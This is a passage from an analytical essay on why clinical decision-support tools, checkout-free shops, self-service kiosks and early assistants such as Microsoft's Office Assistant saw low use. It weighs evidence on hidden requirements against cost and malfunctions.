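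The program held a profile of each disease, listing about 85 findings on average. Each finding had two main scores, one from 0 to 5 for how strongly it pointed to the disease and one from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever scored 0 and 4 because it is too common in other illnesses to suggest this one, but most patients with the disease have it. Preparing a profile meant reading 50 to 250 articles and usually took two to four weeks of full-time work.

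When the group tested the program in 1982 on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it performed impressively but had trouble with the order of events. Although a patient whose pain began hours ago near the navel and then moved to the lower right probably has appendicitis, the program could record that the pain was acute or chronic, but not that it had moved.

Using INTERNIST-1 took even longer than using MYCIN. A case typically took 60 to 90 minutes, because the doctor had to translate it into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, type them in and wait while the program worked through the possibilities. Only people with an account on SUMEX, the same Stanford machine that ran MYCIN, could run cases directly, and getting an account required a US government research grant. Almost no doctors could therefore use INTERNIST-1, so its absence from ordinary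 practice isn't evidence of what they thought of it.

Miller and his colleague Fred Masarie nevertheless came to think that faster computers and wider access would not have been enough. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that the early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of how to help with diagnosis, which had contributed to the lack of acceptance. In the Greek Oracle model, the doctor supplies the data and then waits for the program to give a diagnosis. But doctors with a difficult case usually have some idea of what is wrong and want help with one part of the problem.

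The group therefore turned the same knowledge into a set of tools, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer and answered in seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could ask which findings best confirm a suspected disease, or enter a handful of symptoms and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For example, four findings, including a fever and a heart murmur, produced 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis and see which findings it left unexplained. On this view, INTERNIST-1 did not meet the requirement that a program answer the doctor's own question and leave the rest of the reasoning to the doctor.

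That reading rests mainly on the developers' own experience, and what happened to QMR supports it only in part. QMR removed the long wait, the need for a grant and the doctor's passive role. It became a commercial product in the early 1990s, but sales eventually faltered and it is no longer on the market. Miller suspects that this happened because the company invested too little in training buyers. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, his team had found that capable doctors could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture, and needed to work on their own problems beside an experienced user. Doctors may also have wanted help with diagnosis less often than QMR's designers supposed, and sales alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

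### Warnings inside the patient's record

Electronic health records already hold the patient's drugs, allergies and test results, so software can compare each new order with them and display a warning when a rule applies. An interruptive warning stops the work until the doctor responds, while a passive one stays on the page. The doctor does not have to find a terminal, retype a result or even decide to ask, which removes most of the obstacles that worried MYCIN's builders. Doctors still override a large share of the warnings, either by dismissing them or by going against the advice. Reviews of drug-safety warnings have found override rates from about half to more than nine in ten.

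Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because there are so many, results from decisions that each look sensible on their own. A team that writes a rule about one danger usually sets it to fire readily, because a missed case is a visible failure and an unnecessary warning takes only a few seconds to dismiss. Other teams do the same for other dangers. The doctor receives all of these warnings, learns that most need no action, and starts to close them without reading, including the important ones. The nurse's pager in the earlier example had the same problem. A hospital can test each of its hundreds of rules and still not limit how many warnings a doctor sees in a day.

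*A Survey of Primary Care Clinician Experiences* (Agovi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) covers a tool that helps clinicians identify patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV infection. The tool's warning was passive and appeared only if someone had filled in a sexual history questionnaire and the answers showed a risk. One clinician in Texas described being "subjected to easily 3 to 5" alerts for each patient, each adding minutes of work. For someone who sees 20 patients a day, that would be 60 to 100 alerts, which would take 60 to 100 minutes even at one minute each.

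Only 15 of the 33 clinicians who replied knew about the questionnaire, and nine had used it. Twelve of the 15 thought the warning appropriate for primary care, but only six thought it fitted their existing work. The designers had assumed that the questionnaire would get done, but one respondent felt that staff already "'screen' our patients to death". These replies are weak evidence that a new prompt has to compete with all the existing ones, because only 12 per cent of those eligible replied and only ten respondents wrote comments. Agovi and colleagues think true awareness was probably even lower.

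An override rate can't show how many warnings doctors dismiss because of fatigue. A doctor may close a warning out of habit or because the patient has taken the drug safely for years, and the log entry often looks the same in either case.

### What 67 studies found

The broadest recent evidence is *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025), which covers 67 papers on hospital systems and sorts the reported influences on use by how long each system had been running. It cites an earlier meta-analysis in which average uptake was 34.2 per cent, so low use is normal for such tools.

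Some papers covered more than one date, which gave the reviewers 70 sets of findings. Poor fit with existing work, including interruptions, duplicated data entry and alert fatigue, was a barrier in 28 of these, while good fit helped in 13. The system's advantages over what clinicians had before, including its usefulness, were reported as a barrier in 17 sets and a benefit in 36. Beliefs about the system, including trust, were a barrier in only four. On these counts, clinicians who had a system tended to see its value but object to how it fitted into their work. One would expect this if the specifications had left out workplace conditions, and a general distrust of computers explains it less well.

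Users rarely raised doubts about the data behind the advice until seven to twelve months after introduction, when they understood the systems better. This suggests that their distrust did not come only from unfamiliarity. Between two and five years, clinicians often reported combining the advice with their own judgement and rejecting it when the two conflicted. Workarounds appeared mainly after five years, as did reports that changes to the warnings had reduced alert fatigue.

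These counts show how many studies mentioned each influence, not how much it lowered use. About half the studies used questionnaires, which tend to cover what their authors thought to ask about. The evidence for different periods also came from different systems, so Newton and colleagues could not follow the same clinicians as they gained experience. Newton and colleagues excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers that did not report when the evaluation took place.

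### A useful tool that doctors seldom opened

Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, tested a tool for back, joint and muscle problems in general practices in the English West Midlands. Ten practices had the tool for three months and nine carried on as usual. When a clinician entered a relevant diagnosis in the record, a link to the tool appeared. Clinicians opened it for 365 of 4,268 eligible patients, or 8.6 per cent. Those who opened it opted out of its treatment recommendations only 5 per cent of the time, so nearly all the lost use came before anyone saw the advice. That opt-out rate is far below the usual override rates for warnings, probably in part because these clinicians had chosen to open the tool.

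Some evidence suggests the advice was good. Reviewers who did not know which practices had the tool found poor management in 2 of 60 patient records where clinicians had used it, against 15 of 60 in the comparison practices. That comparison is biased towards the tool, because in the first group it counted poor management only at visits where someone had opened the tool. When all visits were counted, the figures were 8 of 60 and 15 of 60, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Across all patients in the ten practices, whether or not anyone opened the tool, the only clear change was more advice about exercise and self-care.

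In 18 interviews, clinicians spoke well of the tool's content, but general practitioners (GPs) said that software for one kind of problem suited them badly because their patients often have several problems and there is little time. In the trial, clinicians used the tool less often for patients with pain in several places (23 of 954, or 2.4 per cent) than for those with back pain (9.6 per cent), knee or leg pain (11.6 per cent) or shoulder pain (13.7 per cent). The tool had a separate pathway for each region of the body, so it had no obvious starting point for a patient with pain in several regions.

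The tool missed the requirement to work in a short appointment with a patient who has more than one complaint. The difference in use between patients supports this reading better than the interviews do, because it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of their own behaviour. But the reading explains only part of the low use. Excluding patients with pain in several places and those with no recorded location, use rises only to 342 of 3,224, or 10.6 per cent. Time may account for some of the remaining non-use, since the tool took 4 minutes 39 seconds on average, nearly half of a standard ten-minute appointment.

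The trial also compared GPs with first contact practitioners, who specialise in muscle and joint problems. Among those who used the tool at all, GPs used it about five times each and the specialists about twelve. Hill and colleagues suggest that specialists see such cases often enough to form a habit. The specialists may instead have had more occasions to use the tool, but Hill and colleagues do not report how many patients each group saw. Timing may also have affected use, because the trial was short, the tool was new, and in most practices one clinician had the training and passed it on to the others.

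### A tool that doctors found easy to use but hard to reach

The second trial concerned infections of the blood, MYCIN's original subject. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* (Palm, Alaid and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,056 patients with staphylococcus bacteria in their blood at five German university hospitals. The tool led the doctor through treatment guidelines as a series of choices. Each ward began with its usual care and got access to the tool on a randomly chosen date. Hospital deaths were no worse after the switch, by the trial's preset margin, but use of vancomycin, an antibiotic that doctors often give unnecessarily in such cases, did not clearly fall.

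In a survey after the trial, 19 of 40 doctors said they had used the tool, and 16 of the 19 had used it in only a quarter of their cases. If the other three had used it every time and all 40 had seen equal numbers of patients, the doctors would have used it in 17.5 per cent of cases. Ratings for ease of use were consistently high, but doctors commented that it was hard to get to the tool, which the hospitals had not integrated well into their clinical computer systems.

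Doctors needed to be able to open the tool from the laboratory report where they learn of the infection. Palm and colleagues had foreseen this and planned for every relevant report to include a link that opened the tool with the patient's data already loaded, but concerns about IT security prevented it. The designers therefore knew the requirement, but an institution's rules kept them from meeting it. Similarly, MYCIN's builders knew that they needed a connection to the laboratory's computers but could not provide one.

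Doctors might instead have reasonably seen no need for the software, because these hospitals had infectious disease specialists who approached the doctors of affected patients without waiting for a request. But some doctors did treat patients without the specialist help that the tool was supposed to replace. Among patients with *Staphylococcus aureus*, the more dangerous species, 65 per cent had a specialist consultation before the switch and 51 per cent after it, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

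The survey can't show how much each explanation contributed. It covered only 40 doctors across five hospitals and took place six months after the trial, when some users had probably left. The researchers had planned to log each use of the tool, which would have shown whether doctors opened it more often when no specialist had come, but the hospitals' staff councils opposed the monitoring.

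## Self-service kiosks and checkout-free shops

Doctors could usually ignore an advice program they disliked, but customers often cannot avoid a kiosk, because the business that installs it may also remove the person who used to serve them. If the kiosk fails to meet a hidden requirement of the task, the evidence then appears more in sales, theft, complaints and lawsuits than in usage figures. High prices and breakdowns can have similar effects, and for the unstaffed clinic described here, they explain more than any hidden requirement does.

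### A supermarket with no till

Amazon built Just Walk Out so that people could shop without queuing to pay. Shoppers scan a payment method at the entrance, take things off the shelves and leave. Amazon (2024) explains that the system links each shopper to their payment method through a temporary code, which expires when they leave. Cameras and weight sensors track the goods. When a hand touches a product, machine-learning software identifies which customer took it and adds it to their virtual basket. Shoppers get a receipt after they leave.

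Judging by that description, the specification was to work out who took what and charge them correctly, with no scanning and no queue. Amazon used the system in its Go convenience shops and then in Amazon Fresh, a supermarket chain it launched in 2020. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, 47 Fresh shops in the United States and Britain had it.

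In 2024 Amazon took the system out of its American Fresh shops and offered a smart trolley, the Dash Cart, instead. The shopper scans items and weighs loose produce on the trolley, watches the total on its screen, and leaves through a special lane without stopping to pay. Amazon said people doing a big weekly shop wanted a running total so they could keep to a budget.

Ordinary supermarkets don't show a running total either, but at a staffed till shoppers see each price come up and can query it, or hand something back, before paying. Just Walk Out removed that step along with the queue. Shoppers may therefore have needed only to see the total before they paid, which is a narrower requirement than Amazon suggests. The Dash Cart shows the total throughout the trip, so we can't tell from its popularity which of the two they wanted.

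Larger baskets are also more likely to produce a wrong bill. Suppose, for illustration, that the system identifies each item correctly 99.5 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. A receipt for three items would then be completely right 98.5 per cent of the time (0.995³), but one for 40 items only about 82 per cent (0.995⁴⁰). A shopper can check three items from memory but has to unpack the bags to check 40, several of them priced by weight. In its 2024 statement, Amazon said it was working on "faster and more reliable receipts" for large shops, which suggests that the existing ones were not good enough.

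Cost is a rival explanation. According to Michigan Public's *No more 'just walk out' at Amazon grocery stores*, a 2024 report by the American broadcaster NPR, covering every corner of a large shop with cameras proved unreasonable, and people still had to help the software interpret video and resolve uncertainties. Amazon denies that staff watched live video to produce receipts and says they label shopping data to improve the software. Either way, the system needed human labour as well as equipment. NPR also reported that shoppers were wary of the entry gates and constant cameras, a concern unrelated to totals.

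Amazon had an obvious motive to emphasise its customers' wishes over its own costs. The best evidence for its account is that it paid to add a scale and a screen to the trolleys, which would have made little sense if nobody wanted them. Its figures for the cart are weaker evidence. Dash Cart users spend 10 per cent more than other Fresh shoppers, but people planning a large shop may be more likely to choose the cart. Repeat users account for more than 80 per cent of daily cart transactions, but that figure doesn't show how many people tried the cart once and gave up.

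### Stadiums, hospitals and the closure of Amazon's own shops

The same system spread in smaller shops. In 2024, more than 140 sites run by outside businesses had it. By early 2026, Amazon counted over 360 in five countries, plus staff breakrooms in more than 40 of its own North American warehouses. New sites have continued to open. In September 2026, 365 Retail Markets (2026), a company in Amazon's partner network, announced a checkout-free shop at a technical college in Washington State.

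A sports fan buying a drink has little use for a running total and misses part of the game while queuing. Hospital staff on night shifts want food at hours when keeping a cashier on duty may not be worth the cost, and in some hospitals they can pay by swiping their work badge. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the specification (S) was much the same in the supermarket and the stadium, but the requirements (R) were different.

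Amazon's figures fit this account. The first such shop at Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle, reportedly had 85 per cent more transactions and 112 per cent more sales per game, and BayCare, a Florida hospital group, cut the wait at one cafeteria from 25 minutes to three. But sellers pick their best examples, and a newly fitted shop might sell more with any kind of till. The growth in outside sites is better evidence, because those businesses pay for the system and have no reason to keep adding it just to benefit Amazon.

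Amazon nevertheless closed the shops it had built the system for. It announced the closure of its 19 British Fresh shops in September 2025, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Just Walk Out tech survives as Amazon calls time on Go*. In January 2026 it said it would also close its 14 Go shops and the remaining 58 Fresh shops, according to Wahba (2026), *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*. Amazon's stated reason was that it had not yet found "a truly distinctive customer experience with the right economic model" for large-scale expansion.

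A poor range of goods and an expensive way of selling them explain these closures better than a hidden requirement of the checkout does. The Go shops were small and sold a limited range, which is where Amazon said the system worked best, and they closed. The American Fresh shops were switching to the cart with the running total, and they closed too. If the checkout had caused the closures, at least one of the chains should have done better. Wahba blames dull merchandise, and Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, said that neither chain had the skill in choosing and presenting goods that physical shops need. The closures therefore don't settle whether customers want checkout-free shopping.

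In the 2024 removal, Amazon changed the checkout but kept the shops open. This is much better evidence about the checkout than a closure, which ends every part of a shop's operation at once.

### What a cashier does besides scanning

NPR described the Dash Cart as essentially a self-checkout on wheels, and ordinary self-checkout has a longer history of trouble. The customer scans each item and pays at a machine, so the specification covers two parts of a cashier's work, recording the goods and taking the money. A cashier also checks the age of someone buying alcohol, recognises loose vegetables that have no barcode, notices when an item fails to scan and helps confused customers. The cashier's presence also makes it harder to leave without paying. Shops did not have to list these duties separately while one person did them all.

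Some hidden task requirements are easy to see once the machine is in place. An attendant can check a customer's age, but the customer then has to wait for a person. Produce is harder. Uttara Ananthakrishnan, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that grocery shops have so much variety that "not everything has a code", that many items need weighing, and that a lot of customers dislike having to do the work themselves.

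According to Michigan Public, retailers were reconsidering self-checkout by 2024 because it was prone to theft and shoppers' mistakes. Both problems arise only when people use the machines, so neither is a sign of low uptake. A shop can lose money on self-checkout even when customers use it heavily, and a retailer that removes the machines for this reason is abandoning something its customers still use. Heavy use may not show that customers prefer the machines, if the alternative is a long queue at the one staffed till.

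In a hypothetical example, a shop's machines handle $50,000 of sales a week and save $1,500 in wages. If unpaid goods rise by 1 per cent of sales, the shop loses $500 and is still $1,000 better off. If they rise by 3 per cent of sales, the loss cancels the saving, even if every customer likes the machines.

Whether preventing theft counts as a hidden requirement of the cashier's job depends partly on what the retailer expected. Every retailer knows that people steal, but few could have known how much theft a cashier's presence prevented before removing the cashier. A shop that forecast a 1 per cent loss and got 3 per cent has learnt something about the cashier's job. If a shop's losses matched its forecast and it later found it could hire staff more cheaply, it has learnt nothing new about the task. An outside observer can't tell these cases apart from the decision to remove the machines.

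Retailers need self-checkout to deter theft, but customers don't, much as the missing entries in Garfinkel's clinic folders mattered to researchers but not to the staff. Measures that deter theft, such as checking receipts or locking the machine until an attendant comes, may make self-checkout less useful to customers and so reduce uptake.

Theft is also hard to tell from honest mistakes in the records. A customer who enters cherries as cheaper grapes may be committing fraud or may have pressed the wrong button, and the till records a sale of grapes either way. Retailers would want to respond to fraud with more supervision and to mistakes with clearer screens. Hospitals have the same difficulty interpreting overridden warnings.

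### Ordering food with a queue behind you

An employee at a restaurant counter takes orders and is also partly blamed when things are slow. Temple University's *Navigating the “Waiting Line” Effect in Self-Service Technology Ordering* describes the first of three experiments by the university's Lu Lu and Wangoo Lee. Participants imagined ordering in a fast-casual restaurant, either at a kiosk or from a member of staff, while people lined up behind them. Those who imagined the kiosk reported more time pressure, although the queue was the same. The results also suggested that a queue led people to order faster, spend less and stick to familiar dishes.

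Lu's explanation is that customers can blame an employee for a delay but feel responsible for it themselves at a kiosk. Two further experiments tested this. In one, participants ordered from a web page that imitated a kiosk menu, and some first saw a message in which the restaurant took full responsibility for any delay. Those who saw the message reported less pressure than those who didn't. In the other, a single queue feeding several kiosks caused less pressure than a separate queue for each. Lu and Lee argue that this is because customers sharing a queue also shared responsibility for the people waiting in it.

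The message's effect is the most informative result. The message didn't shorten the queue or simplify the menu, so it should have had no effect if people felt rushed only because others were waiting. However, participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and they were imagining the queue and spending no money. Temple's accounts of the research give the direction of each effect but not its size, so it is hard to tell how much a restaurant would lose.

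In real restaurants, by contrast, Karen Gedenk, Kai Widdecke and Cord Otten found that a fast-food company's customers spent more when they ordered from a kiosk instead of an employee. In the University of Hamburg interview *Human or machine* (2023), Gedenk reports that kiosk customers spent 14 per cent more in one study and 16 per cent more in another. The team used transaction records from 20 restaurants and surveyed customers at two of them to find out why. Kiosk customers spent more partly because the kiosk offers extra items every time, which employees do not always do, and partly because people are less embarrassed to buy unhealthy food at a screen, where they feel less observed.

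Customers in Lu and Lee's study felt pressure from the people behind them, while those in Gedenk's felt it from the employee in front of them. Both findings can be true, because a kiosk removes the employee but not the queue. Temple University says its result applies only when a queue forms, and cites a study by Appetize, a maker of ordering and payment systems, that found higher revenue from self-service when nobody was waiting.

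Gedenk's data have the great advantage of coming from real purchases, but customers chose where to order. People buying for a family may prefer the kiosk because they have a long list, which would make kiosk orders larger even if the machine had no effect. A restaurant could test Lu and Lee's claim with its own records by comparing kiosk and counter orders at busy and quiet times. If a queue behind the customer matters as they say, the kiosk's advantage should shrink during the lunch rush, but less so in restaurants with one shared queue.

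Neither team set out to explain why people avoid kiosks, and their results don't suggest that customers avoided them. The hidden requirement is that customers need time to choose without feeling that they are holding others up, and they could use the kiosk without getting it. They had some of this at the counter because the employee shared the blame for delays. The requirement concerns the restaurant's layout as much as the software, so testing the kiosk in a laboratory with nobody waiting would not reveal it.

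Whether a kiosk counts as a success also depends on whether it is judged by the company's sales or by its customers' nutrition. In Gedenk's research, kiosk orders were larger, but they also contained 32 per cent more sugar and 42 per cent more trans fats.

### An unstaffed clinic in a shopping mall

The American company Forward tried to automate medical visits, which involve much more than taking an order. It had run staffed clinics with a monthly membership since 2017. In 2023 it turned to the CarePod, a metal booth that led patients through a visit on large screens, with no doctor or nurse present. Patients were to take their own blood and test themselves for diseases such as COVID-19. Forward closed in November 2024, about a year after raising $100 million for the project.

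Most of what is known comes from former employees. Business Insider's *Inside Forward's failed attempt to revolutionize the doctor's office with AI* (2024) draws on anonymous interviews with 11 of them. Three said that automated blood draws routinely failed to collect enough blood during the first half of 2024, and one put the failure rate at well over half. Three also said that patients frequently got stuck inside the booths. Former staff with grievances may exaggerate, and Forward did not respond to requests for comment, but different people gave similar accounts of the faults.

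These are malfunctions. The CarePod was supposed to take blood, and the fear of getting stuck in a medical booth explains why people would avoid it without any appeal to unstated requirements. Customers who stayed away for that reason were not misjudging a good machine.

The blood draws do include one hidden requirement, which is knowing where on the arm to place the device. According to one of the former employees, patients often put it where it could not draw enough blood. Clinicians learn to take blood through practice, much as Polanyi's medical students learn to apply a list of symptoms, and the device might have worked well in trained hands. Forward's domain assumption was that an untrained patient, alone in a booth, would place it correctly. The company could have discovered that this was false by watching a few dozen people try, without waiting to see whether the public wanted the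 product.

Price probably mattered as well. A CarePod membership cost $100 a month and did not include the staffed clinics, whose membership had started at $150. A patient saved $50 a month by giving up the doctors. Forward did not accept insurance, so anyone who already had it was paying a second time for basic care. Six former employees said fewer patients than the company had hoped wanted to try the booths, and three, including two who had worked in sales, said the teams rarely met their targets.

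The cost of the booths added to the problem of weak demand. Four former employees said that the first two cost more than $1 million each to make. At $100 a month, a booth would need about 833 members for a full year to recover $1 million, before rent, staff or laboratory costs. Landlords were also reluctant, because the booths were subject to building codes and had no record of attracting customers. Forward had planned to launch 3,200 booths within a year but launched five.

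Wicklund (2024) offers an explanation closer to a hidden requirement in *Forward Falls Flat*. He argues that using a booth that recreates a whole doctor's visit still means going to a different place, and that people who want such a visit will go to their doctor. He points to HealthSpot, a similar booth that appeared in 2012. Its maker raised almost $50 million, built close to 200 booths and made deals with major hospital groups, but went bankrupt in 2016. By contrast, Pursuant Health, which began with a vision-testing kiosk in 2007, has more than 4,600 kiosks in shops.

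The comparison is useful because Pursuant's kiosks survived. But they do a smaller job in places where people are already shopping, and they probably cost far less to build, so the comparison can't separate the burden of an extra trip from the price. Wicklund's argument would be more convincing if a reliable CarePod, priced like an ordinary visit, had also gone unused, but nobody tested that. On the available evidence, breakdowns and money explain the CarePod's failure better than anything Forward overlooked about what patients want from a doctor, though it may have overlooked something.

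### Check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use

Labcorp, an American medical-testing company, gave kiosks a much simpler job. From 2016, patients checked in for blood and urine tests on a touchscreen instead of with a receptionist. Blind patients sued. The fullest account of the design is Gupta Wessler's *Brief for Respondents* (2025), which the patients' lawyers filed at the US Supreme Court, so it presents one side's reading of the evidence.

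According to the lawyers, Labcorp expected the system to save $14 million a year and internally recorded a "risk" that blind patients would be unable to check in. The first supplier proposal it received was for an accessible kiosk, but it chose an iPad-based model and left the screen-reading software switched off and the headphone sockets covered. Staff training described the kiosks as mandatory. Blind patients had to ask for help, often from a stranger, and give out personal medical details in a waiting room.

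If that account is right, Labcorp knew about the requirement before the kiosks reached the public and did not build it in, so it did not need low uptake to discover it. The inventor of the Bankograph likewise knew before its launch that customers needed cash. The patients' expert said that accessible kiosks were readily available and cost-effective, so expense would be a poor excuse, though it may still have been a motive.

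The two sides also disagreed about what non-use meant. Records showed that about a third of all patients did not use the kiosks during one limited period, and Labcorp took this as evidence that they preferred not to. The patients' lawyers replied that the records showed only what people did. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Labcorp also argued that many blind patients were unharmed because staff helped them at the front desk, which they preferred. One blind patient whose testimony Labcorp relied on had never learnt that the kiosks existed, so his not using them on that occasion is not evidence of his preferences.

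The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a class action can include people who suffered no injury, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without deciding. According to SCOTUSblog, the trial court had approved two different definitions of the class, so the case did not really present the question. *LabCorp v. Davis*, an account by the law firm Audet & Partners, reports that the dismissal let the class action go forward. The dismissal did not settle whether the kiosks were unlawful.

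Julian Vargas, one of the patients suing Labcorp, also sued Quest Diagnostics, another testing company, in 2019, and that case has gone further. After a trial, the judge ruled in 2023 that Quest had broken the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, and awarded Vargas $4,000 under Californian law. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that finding in *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc*, still listed the litigation as ongoing in July 2026.

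The Quest ruling identifies a missing requirement more specific than accessibility. Staff need to know when a patient arrives. The court found that Vargas had no way to tell a phlebotomist, the person who takes the blood, that he had arrived. Employees were generally not in the check-in area. A receptionist would have seen him come in without his having to do anything. The kiosk recorded arrivals only from people who could find and read its screen.

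Quest later added a feature that let blind patients start audio instructions by swiping with three fingers. The judge held that Quest had not broken the law on a later visit by Vargas, when the feature was in place. But an expert who visited 24 centres with the feature found technical problems at every one, many of which prevented check-in. Quest's specification included the requirement by then, so the remaining problem was a malfunction.

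Overall uptake would have been a poor way to find any of this. If one patient in 100 were blind and all the others used the kiosk, uptake would be 99 per cent. The evidence came from complaints by 29 visually impaired people and the testimony of six who had visited seven centres. The appeal judges upheld an order for a reliable way to summon a phlebotomist quickly and easily, but did not require Quest to replace its kiosks.

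## Early chatbots and assistants that people stopped using

Kiosks make customers work through fixed screens. Assistants and chatbots were supposed to be easier, because people could ask for things in ordinary words or get help without asking. Many of the best-known ones from before about 2022 disappointed their users. Some misread what people wanted, which is a failure at the stated task. Others broke a hidden requirement by behaving in ways a human helper would have known to avoid, such as repeating an offer after a refusal. Some did both. A rough test for separating the two failures is whether people would still have complained if the software had understood every request perfectly.

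### What Microsoft's researchers learnt about helping

Microsoft's Office Assistant, which shipped with Office 97 in January 1997, was an animated character that answered questions and offered tips. The default character was a paper clip named Clippit, though almost everyone called it Clippy. The assistant grew out of a research project that began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 paper reposted in 2013, describes that research in detail.

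The researchers first tested how well a person could do the job. They gave people tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Like Suchman before them, the researchers compared this to watching through a keyhole.

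Users took bad advice seriously, and some started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts read this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same. With practice they learnt to offer advice less readily, to word it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and to break it into small steps. Microsoft had therefore seen human helpers work out some of the unwritten rules of helping about three years before the Assistant went on sale.

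The team's prototype for Excel used clues such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus or an undone command to estimate the probability that a user wanted help. Suppose, with invented figures, that users want help at 5 per cent of moments, and pause at 60 per cent of those moments but only 10 per cent of the others. A pause then raises the probability that the user wants help from 5 to 24 per cent. If searching through menus is ten times as common among people who want help, and the two clues are otherwise independent, seeing both raises it to 76 per cent.

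The prototype offered help only when the probability passed a threshold, which users could change with a slider marked "bother me less" at one end. The offer appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing. If the user ignored it, the window vanished with a short apology. The same offer did not come back until the likely problem changed. The prototype also recorded which tasks a user had completed, so its estimates could change as the user's skill grew.

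### What the shipped Assistant left out

The Office 97 version covered thousands of possible user goals, while the prototype covered about 40 problems. But the Office version kept no lasting record of the user, did not estimate the user's skill and considered only the last few actions. It did not use the probability that someone wanted help to decide when to appear. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, his account of the work, that the Office team instead used fairly simple rules to bring up the character with tips. When the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that it would distract people.

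Under its most notorious rule, the Office Assistant in Word offered help with writing a letter when a user typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return. The user usually was writing a letter. The Lumière paper, however, distinguishes a user's goals, meaning the tasks at hand, from needs, meaning the information or actions that would save effort on those tasks. The rule detected the goal of writing a letter and assumed that the user needed help with it. Better language understanding would not have helped, because the software could already recognize well enough when someone was writing a letter.

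Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gives the product team's side in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir Hardcore Software. The team had noticed that office workers who got stuck went to the colleague who knew the software best, and it set out to build that "guru" into the program. Sinofsky calls the letter prompt "really the mistake" and says that accepting the offer opened a complicated set of options that mostly went unused. But he rejects the idea that using more of the researchers' method would have saved the Assistant. He argues that Office had too many commands for the method to choose well among them, and that deciding when to step in was the hardest part. Microsoft never released the full Lumière design in Office, so this disagreement remains open. Both sides agree that the timing of the help was a central problem.

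The Assistant's poor understanding did matter when users asked it a question. Salon (1997) reported, from an interview with Horvitz, that the Assistant guessed the topic of a question from keywords, without formal language processing. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, an extract from a 2010 book, the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass complains that a user who rephrased a question got the same unhelpful answer again. However, Office 95 had a similar question-answering tool, the Answer Wizard, without an animated character. Sinofsky recalls that it worked pretty well and did not disturb the rest of the product. If he remembers correctly, imperfect answers alone were not enough to make people hate a help system.

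Nass also complained that the Assistant kept offering help with letters however often the user refused, and that it never learnt anyone's preferences. He thought fixing these problems would have taken advanced artificial intelligence. That seems too generous to Microsoft, because keeping track of refusals takes little more than a stored note, and the Excel prototype already held back repeated offers.

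In 1998, Microsoft asked Clifford Nass to show that its Office Assistant could be improved. Nass changed how it treated users but not the quality of its help. After each answer, the new version asked whether it had helped. If a user clicked "no", it blamed Microsoft and offered a draft complaint e-mail to finish and send. All 25 people who saw this version loved it. The result suggests that an assistant's manners strongly affect how people feel about it, but the test measured only first impressions. Users might have tired of the joke within a week, and nobody measured whether they used the help more than before.

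There is no public count of how often people accepted the original Assistant's offers either, so the case for its failure rests largely on its reputation. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users for a thesis and judged the character almost a textbook case of bad design. *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes a passage on Swartz's findings. Beginners, the people the Assistant was meant for, were unsure what it was supposed to do. Fairly experienced users blamed it for things that other parts of Word did, such as automatic formatting, so some of the hostility was misplaced.

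Opinion also varied with skill. Sinofsky recalls that in Microsoft's tests, ordinary users often praised the character, while technical users often wanted to turn it off at once. A reader's comment on Hardcore Software describes visiting a company where the chief information officer was furious about Clippy but the support staff all used the Assistant and liked it. That is only one visit, but the pattern makes sense if unrequested help becomes less useful as people learn the program.

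Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and had dropped it by Office 2007. Microsoft (2001) explained that the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". The company was using the retirement to advertise Office XP, so this explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. The way the Assistant interrupted users with unrequested tips is still the best explanation for its reputation. This explanation fits the prototype's history and the most frequent complaint, and it would apply even if the Assistant had always guessed the user's task correctly.

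### When a program should offer help unasked

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which Horvitz published in 1999, lists 12 principles for software that shares work with its user. A University of Wisconsin course still presented them in 2026 as the foundational framework for systems that act unasked. Several of them cover the unwritten rules that the Assistant broke. A program should time its offers to suit the user's attention, make them easy to dismiss, remember recent exchanges and keep learning about the user's needs. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. The first principle is that automation must give users more value than they could get by working the controls themselves.

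Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that read an incoming e-mail and estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not identify the day, it showed the relevant week. If the user did not answer a question, its on-screen character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to come across as a "courteous butler".

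The choice between acting and staying silent depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. Let B be the benefit of giving help that is wanted, compared with staying silent, and C the cost of giving help that is unwanted, again compared with silence. Acting is better on average when the expected benefit, pB, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

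p* = C / (B + C)

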